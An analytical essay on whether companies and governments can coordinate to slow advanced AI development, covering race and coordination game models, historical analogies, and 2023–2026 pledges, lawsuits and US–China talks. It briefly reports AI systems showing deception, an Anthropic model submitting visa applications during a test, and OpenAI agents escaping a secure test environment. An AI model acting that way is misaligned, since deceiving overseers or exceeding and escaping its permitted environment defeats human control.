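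The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without getting its goals right. One key disagreement is whether a system with bad goals would reveal them in early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI systems have already shown some deception, but regard detecting it as an engineering problem. If they are right, there may be no catastrophe for countries to coordinate against. The models below assume that there is some risk.

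### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety two teams would give up to be the first to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the higher *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

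Now suppose both teams know that the leader's ability is greater by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can let it win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth just under *s* − *d*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing its lead, so it chooses a safety level of *d* ÷ *e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the other team could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.4, and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

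The race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the team behind. If the team behind could make a binding promise not to overtake, the leader could choose complete safety and both teams would gain, with the values rising to 1 and 0.5.

The size of the lead is partly luck. If each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
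|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity makes disaster more likely throughout the table because it raises the value of overtaking. Adding teams usually does too, since the best two of five are likely to be closer in ability than two teams on their own. But more teams can make disaster less likely when ability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own ability. If abilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

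In the race model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, because none of them can tell that it is in a close race or too weak to win safely. In the threshold games, by contrast, better information helped players cooperate. The race result weakens the case for AI companies publishing how advanced their systems are, but it applies only to information about ability. Information about a rival's safety measures could make teams safer, because a team would need it to trust the rival's promises.

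### What the race model leaves out

In the model, each added unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers may have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work at all in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which was cautious, came to lead the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They argue that Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety. However, crashes are easy to see and to blame on a company. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media companies have arguably neglected safety, partly because researchers find it much harder to trace harm to a particular product. A danger that stayed hidden until it was too late to correct would be even harder to trace in time.

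The model also has no regulator, the teams can't sign agreements, and only who finishes first matters. RAND (2026) instead describes national competition in AI as five related races, including races to use AI in the military and across the economy. A country that came second in developing the technology could still do well in the other races, so countries would have less reason to take risks to be first.

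Some of the simplifications make the race look safer than it would be. In the model, for example, all the teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A real team that wrongly believed its AI was safe would cut corners without seeing a risk. The percentages in the table therefore can't serve as forecasts, though the reasoning about leads and enmity probably applies more widely.

### When a race becomes a coordination game

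Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, doubts that AI development is a race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses 1 by building weapons, and one who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Grace then adds a chance, *p*, that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 whoever did it. The expected results for one player are:

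| | Build | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The other player holds back | 9 − 20*p* | 0 |
| The other player builds | −1 − 10*p* | −10 |

In Grace's example, the chance of destruction is 50 percent. If the other player holds back, a player who builds expects to lose 1, so it would rather hold back too. If the other builds, it expects to lose 6 by building and 10 by holding back, so it would rather build. Each wants to do what the other does, which makes this a coordination game. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a coordination game if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, each player would hold back even if the other built.

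Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and they strongly affect the result. If each player lost 100 from destruction instead of 10, the situation would become a coordination game once the chance of destruction reached about 8 percent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Two governments that accepted that estimate could still be playing different games if one thought extinction was ten times as bad as losing to a rival and the other thought the two were about equally bad.

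Safety research can also spread to rivals. In another of Grace's models, a player who puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also benefits the other side. Even when the chance that uncontrolled AI causes doom is only 7 percent and the rival is racing at full speed, the player does best to work entirely on safety. This result depends on the rival using the research, which a company that expected to win might not do.

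### How AI compares with the earlier dangers

Scientists could give a range for the carbon dioxide concentration at which the polar ice might reach a tipping point, but nobody can give a comparable range for AI. Researchers can measure computing power and test scores, but they don't know at what level people would lose control, or whether such a level exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects any loss of control to be gradual, with no single moment when it happens. Theory and experiments suggest that cooperation breaks down under this much uncertainty, unless countries believe the loss would be enormous.

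Restraint in AI development resembles polio eradication, because one developer that builds an uncontrollable system could undo the restraint of all the others. Free riding is usually a small problem in such cases, but an AI developer that continues expects a large reward and may not believe that it is endangering itself. Finding a way to make AI safe is closer to deflecting an asteroid, because one success could protect everyone, provided that all developers adopted it.

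There is much more to gain from continuing to develop advanced AI than there was from continuing to make the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while advanced AI is the main business of companies such as Anthropic. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Governments also want AI for their armed forces and their economies.

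On the other hand, few organisations would have to agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, a group this small should find cooperation easier than nearly two hundred countries do. Chip supply is also concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could therefore withhold chips from countries that refused to join an agreement, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with outsiders. This would work less well if developers learned to do more with fewer or older chips. Ferguson thinks the only real constraints on either race are financial and physical.

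Checking compliance would be harder than it was with ozone. Scientists can detect banned CFCs in the air, but training an AI model leaves no such trace. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to information that companies want to keep secret. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's progress, commissioned by Anthropic. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, apparently because it might help competitors. If a company that invites inspectors in won't publish such evidence, rival governments will find it hard to agree on what to show each other.

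### Is AI still a slow-moving threat?

METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

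These forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at under 4 percent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that spring, the forecasters had already brought forward their dates for automating software engineering, a lesser milestone, by more than a year.

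The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were reacting too strongly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's report covers the automation of AI research and does not address whether this would lead to AI that surpasses experts in other fields. Davidson disagrees in *Updates from METR report* (2026), treating the report as moderate evidence that automated research would keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

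Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as some readers of the report had assumed. In informal polls, staff said they worked up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40 percent, which implies that AI made them only about 1.3 times faster. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI asked what they would give up to avoid returning to an older model, not to avoid losing AI altogether.

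Other evidence also suggests slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolations from test scores imply AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for work that nobody can specify as a task, even when AI does everything that can be specified. But recent history gives us reason not to dismiss forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters and the public had both expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

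Mowshowitz thinks AI that can take over AI research is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and concludes that a good plan has to work whether it arrives then or later, which seems right. If the shortest forecasts are correct, AI is no longer a slow-moving threat, and disbelief and rivalry explain inaction better than impatience does. There would also be very little time to negotiate a treaty, since the pandemic treaty has taken about five years so far.

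### Covid-19 as a guide

People who expect AI to develop gradually often hope that governments will learn along the way. In such a "slow takeoff", people would gain experience with weaker systems, see warning signs and have time to agree that there was a serious problem. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna pointed out that the Covid-19 pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most governments had failed to use them. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one.

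Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the warning signs came years ahead. Shah added that developers could prevent dangerous AI from existing, whereas governments in 2020 had to limit the damage from a virus that already existed. Shah also thought that Covid-19 had posed many new problems. Another reader countered that several of the worst failures, such as regulators holding up tests, could have been avoided without new knowledge, and Shah agreed that this weakened the point.

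A third reader thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, whereas everyone would notice AI doing more and more of the economy's work. Krakovna answered that people could notice this and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, someone whose household robot behaved well might take that as proof that fears about more powerful AI were exaggerated.

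Britain's slow response to the second wave, when the virus was familiar, supports Krakovna's pessimism. But Krakovna later noted that governments had generally reacted faster to new variants, which suggests they could also learn from smaller AI accidents. AI is harder in two ways the comparison leaves out, because no large industry made its money by letting the virus spread, and a country could slow the virus at home but may have no defence against an uncontrollable AI built elsewhere. AI is easier in that slowing it would mainly require decisions by a few companies and governments, whereas lockdowns required billions of people to change their daily lives.

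### Could developers and governments hold back?

Grace thinks people exaggerate how hard it would be to slow AI down. Societies have restrained many valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries with very different cultures have often done so without a treaty. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Grace adds that if AI really would kill its makers, they would sacrifice nothing by holding back. If they knew the danger, they would need no treaty to stop them, just as people need none to avoid eating sand because they know it's bad for them.

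The examples show that useful technologies are not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that rivals would give up a technology they expected to bring them wealth and military power within a few years. The comparison with sand applies only once people believe in the danger, and they still disagree about it. Grace also wrote in December 2022, when less money was at stake than now.

Others want a formal agreement. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause, followed by an international deal. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the computing power used to train AI, require monitoring of large collections of chips, and restrict research that could make dangerous AI easier to build. The research limits address a real weakness of chip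 controls, but they would be very hard to enforce because an idea for a better algorithm can fit in an email.

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine do today. Most other countries have promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, and inspectors check what they do with their uranium and plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union, despite deep hostility, also agreed to limit their arsenals. The global number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

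The analogy between nuclear weapons and advanced AI has limits. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning, and no company sold them to the public. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make in secret, while chips and algorithms have many ordinary uses. The nuclear treaties also came after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. And a country can own a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that building it might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

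Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that the treaty banning them has limited means of enforcement. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which was possible partly because legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with nuclear power, where no arms race developed because accidents mainly harm the country that allows them and public opposition held the industry back in many places. That argument works for accidents with local effects, but it doesn't cover military AI, which they leave out, or a system that escapes control and harms everyone.

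In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied a different idea from the nuclear age, deterrence, to AI. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres, and that fear of this would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require states to trust each other. In the race model, it makes winning less attractive, because a leader that pulled too far ahead could lose everything it had built.

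But a bid for AI dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, may not be obvious. A government would have to guess how close its rival was to a threshold that nobody can locate. It could strike too early and start a war over an ordinary data centre, or strike too late to achieve anything. The threat of a strike also encourages states to hide and protect their projects, which would make accidents harder for outsiders to detect.

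### The case against slowing down

A common objection is that slowing down would help whoever refuses to. Grace summarises a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, leaving the outcome to more reckless developers. In the race model, a leader that gives up its lead makes the race more dangerous. This is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but a weaker one against stopping together. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down. Each would still need a way to check that the other had complied. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the methods for training advanced AI, in which case racing ahead would not stop China from getting them.

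Delaying advanced AI would also delay its benefits. Some people hope that it will cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, and some of those it could help might not live long enough to benefit. How much this should count against delay depends on how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Someone who estimates that chance at one in a million has little reason to postpone a cure, but a 10 percent chance would be a very strong reason.

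Narayanan and Kapoor object to concentrating control of powerful AI in a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same models and share their flaws, fewer outside researchers could study the risks, and defenders could lose access to tools that find security holes. They also think restrictions would become more oppressive as the technology got cheaper. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage whatever its cause, such as by strengthening computer security and screening orders for dangerous biological material. Much of this would be worthwhile even if they are wrong about AI. Resilience would help less against a system capable enough to defeat every defence, a possibility they doubt.

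Resilience also costs money before anything has gone wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They warn that without this investment, governments may be forced into harsher and less effective controls. Pandemic preparedness budgets give little reason to expect that governments will fund resilience unprompted.

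## The record on advanced AI: what companies and governments have agreed

Companies, researchers and governments have signed many statements about advanced AI since 2023. Signing a statement about a danger costs very little compared with preparing for it. None of the steps in this table was legally binding.

| Date | Step | What people asked for or promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | No leading company paused |
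| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and their companies kept building more capable models |
| July 2023 | Promises to the Biden White House | Seven companies promised outside testing, protection against theft of their models and other safeguards | More companies joined, but compliance was uneven |
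| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, Britain | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to study the risks together | Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 companies promised to set limits on risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within them | About a dozen companies had published safety policies by early 2025 |
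| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 countries endorsed open, inclusive and ethical AI | The United States and Britain did not sign |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Neither the United States nor China adopted a ban |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | Voluntary measures led by industry | US officials continued to reject global rules |

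In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the Biden White House. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders couldn't check.

The Seoul promise was the most demanding, because it committed companies to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe. But each company chose its own limits and could change them later. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

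The summits also moved away from safety. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contrasts the Bletchley text's heavy focus on safety with the Delhi text's emphasis on voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in Delhi, spoke there about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 2 September 2026 the G20 countries published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and economic growth.

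### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

Researchers had left AI companies over safety before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left a year later, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither departure led the companies to call for a slower pace.

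On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei wrote that companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly that day. It took nine hours for all four to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

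It is hard to say how much the resignation mattered. Senior employees of several leading companies had already signed a statement in July asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that warnings about AI systems acting outside human control were also growing louder. Coxon's warning may have prompted the essay, or it may only have given Amodei a good time to publish what he already believed.

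Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Such access would make cheating on a future agreement harder, but it doesn't slow AI development by itself. Evaluators with this access may also be unable to publish what they find, as METR discovered when Anthropic redacted some of its evidence in November.

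Huamani reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Agreeing that AI should advance more slowly also left open how much more slowly, who would measure the pace, and what would happen to a company that moved too fast.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

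US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Yet a shared promise is the obvious solution for companies that would each slow down if the others did.

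The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own to sustain such a suit, and each company can say that it reached its own view. But public statements can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war.

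Good intentions may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an American society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said such arguments belonged before Congress. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

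Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to permit them through a narrow waiver. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. US officials set a precedent for government help in 2020, when they used an emergency law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust claims.

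Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Rowley and Amodei both say the danger could be extreme, but they disagree about who should decide what to do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. It contained four commitments but no dates. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI, did not sign.

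On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC chairman's role probably makes a government antitrust case over the accord less likely, but it doesn't prevent private suits. A State Department spokesman said the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

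On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

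A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. Congress faced the same problem in financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 it created a public body to inspect auditors. AI auditors would need similar inspection before outsiders could put much trust in their conclusions.

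The dates still improve on the promises of 2023, because a journalist can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, although Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all called for a slower pace 17 days before the signing.

### Talks between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

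Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said on 24 September that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi sounded more open to limits. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure AI was "always under human control".

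By the end of the visit, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for dealing with serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both countries had agreed to adopt.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

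A hotline doesn't help if the other government doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments would also have a reason not to report an AI accident, because doing so would reveal what they were building and that they had lost control of it. Blame similarly discourages countries from reporting disease outbreaks.

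On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful even between rivals, since a country loses little by sharing a better test for dangerous behaviour.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what the minimum would be. In a speech the same day, Trump opposed strong regulation of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports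 that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump named AI as an area for cooperation, but it does not mention guardrails. The two governments had therefore agreed on a subject for negotiation more than on a limit.

The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a firmer result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In one interview he described its scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little beyond the start of a war. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement either. If the agreement holds, it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons and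 make a war started by a machine's mistake less likely, but it would not stop either country from building an AI it couldn't control.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining the treaty, but China has no similar way out, because the United States imposes the chip limits to stay ahead and has not offered to lift them in return for restraint. The chip limits may slow Chinese AI, and a longer lead could give American companies more time for safety work, though this only helps if they use the time for that.

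### Rivalry as an argument against limits

American officials have often cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict AI. The administration's July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race*, called for removing rules that hinder American leadership, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership, The Straits Times reported. Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

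Companies have used the argument as well. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. OpenAI had its own interest in the matter, because authors and newspapers were suing it over copyright.

Rivalry gives little reason to refuse a joint limit that both sides can check, but Kratsios opposes joint limits on other grounds. After the September summit, he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Someone with that view would object to a global regulator even if China offered to obey it.

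Chinese leaders present AI governance as a matter of human control and fair access. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for keeping AI under human control and opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination among Asia-Pacific economies and praised the large number of AI models and companies that had emerged, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

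This language fits China's interests. A country with fewer advanced chips gains more from shared rules than the leading country does, and objections to exclusive groups also serve as objections to American export controls. Xi's statements at the two summits call for control and coordination, but not for slower development, and China has set ambitious targets for spreading AI through its economy. None of this proves that Xi is insincere about human control, since a government that depends on controlling its society has reason to fear a technology it can't command. Proposing a specific limit with inspections would test his sincerity, but neither the United States nor China has publicly done so.

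### Where governments and companies did act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales. The EU acted without waiting for the United States or China, but the cost to European industry was modest because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The early stage of the ozone treaty was similar in that the first countries to act had their own reasons to do so.

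California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and report critical incidents. Several of the leading companies are based there, so the state couldn't shift the cost onto foreigners as easily as a government without such companies could. That December, Trump signed an executive order against what the White House called an inconsistent and costly set of state laws.

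OpenAI has also stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. On 26 September 2026, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. This contradicts the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, though pausing to fix a fault is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a slower pace for years.

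The pace of events in autumn 2026 is also evidence against complete inaction. Within a month of Coxon's resignation, the leading companies had endorsed a slowdown, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, and six companies had signed the accord. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, whereas the agreement on an AI channel followed accidents that were small by comparison. That is some evidence that governments can respond to a warning before a catastrophe, though the response so far has required little sacrifice.

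### Why the agreements stop short of slowing AI

Disbelief in the danger is a poor explanation for the companies' behaviour, if their leaders mean what they say. Three of them signed the extinction statement in 2023. They may have selfish reasons to sound worried, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and a joint slowdown could save every company money on computing. But a wish to advertise doesn't easily explain inviting outside evaluators to work in the office. Disbelief explains governments' behaviour better. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for resisting guardrails in September, but he would hardly have put that first if he thought extinction was likely.

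Competition fits more of the evidence. The July statement described it directly, and OpenAI had written it into its safety policy. Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei quickly, as one would expect in a coordination game. But if they had trusted each other's answers, some slowing should have followed, and METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was speeding up. This is suggestive at best, because much of that acceleration may have come before the essay, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has held back a model.

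A company's support for binding rules would be better evidence, because such rules would hold its rivals back too. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements, but its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Someone can consistently prefer one national law to fifty different ones, so the test will be whether OpenAI supports a strict national bill when one has a chance of passing.

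Free riding in the narrow sense is harder to find. Microsoft and Amazon would benefit if audits at other companies prevented a disaster, but an auditor costs them so little that the fee is unlikely to be their reason for not signing the accord. A company that holds back mainly risks losing customers and investors to a rival, and it bears that risk itself.

The antitrust suit can't explain the lack of restraint between 2023 and September 2026, though companies may have worried about such suits earlier. It may now discourage them from discussing a common pace, but it would not stop Congress from setting one or the president from asking for one. The administration met with six companies in December and agreed on dates for hiring auditors. If antitrust law were the main obstacle, the administration would probably have offered the waiver Amodei wanted and asked for a slower pace in return.

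People who want action on advanced AI also disagree about what to do. Signers of the 2025 statement want a ban on superintelligence, Amodei wants a managed pace, and the subscribers' lawyers want regulation without private agreements. Kratsios favours sector-by-sector rules at home and no global authority, while China wants an international organisation and fewer chip controls. Some of these differences are bargaining positions that a good offer could change. Others come from different views of the danger, which more negotiation won't settle. Audits and better security may satisfy a person who fears misuse by criminals, but someone who expects companies to lose control of a system they are about to build would see almost no value in an audit that starts in January and has no end date.
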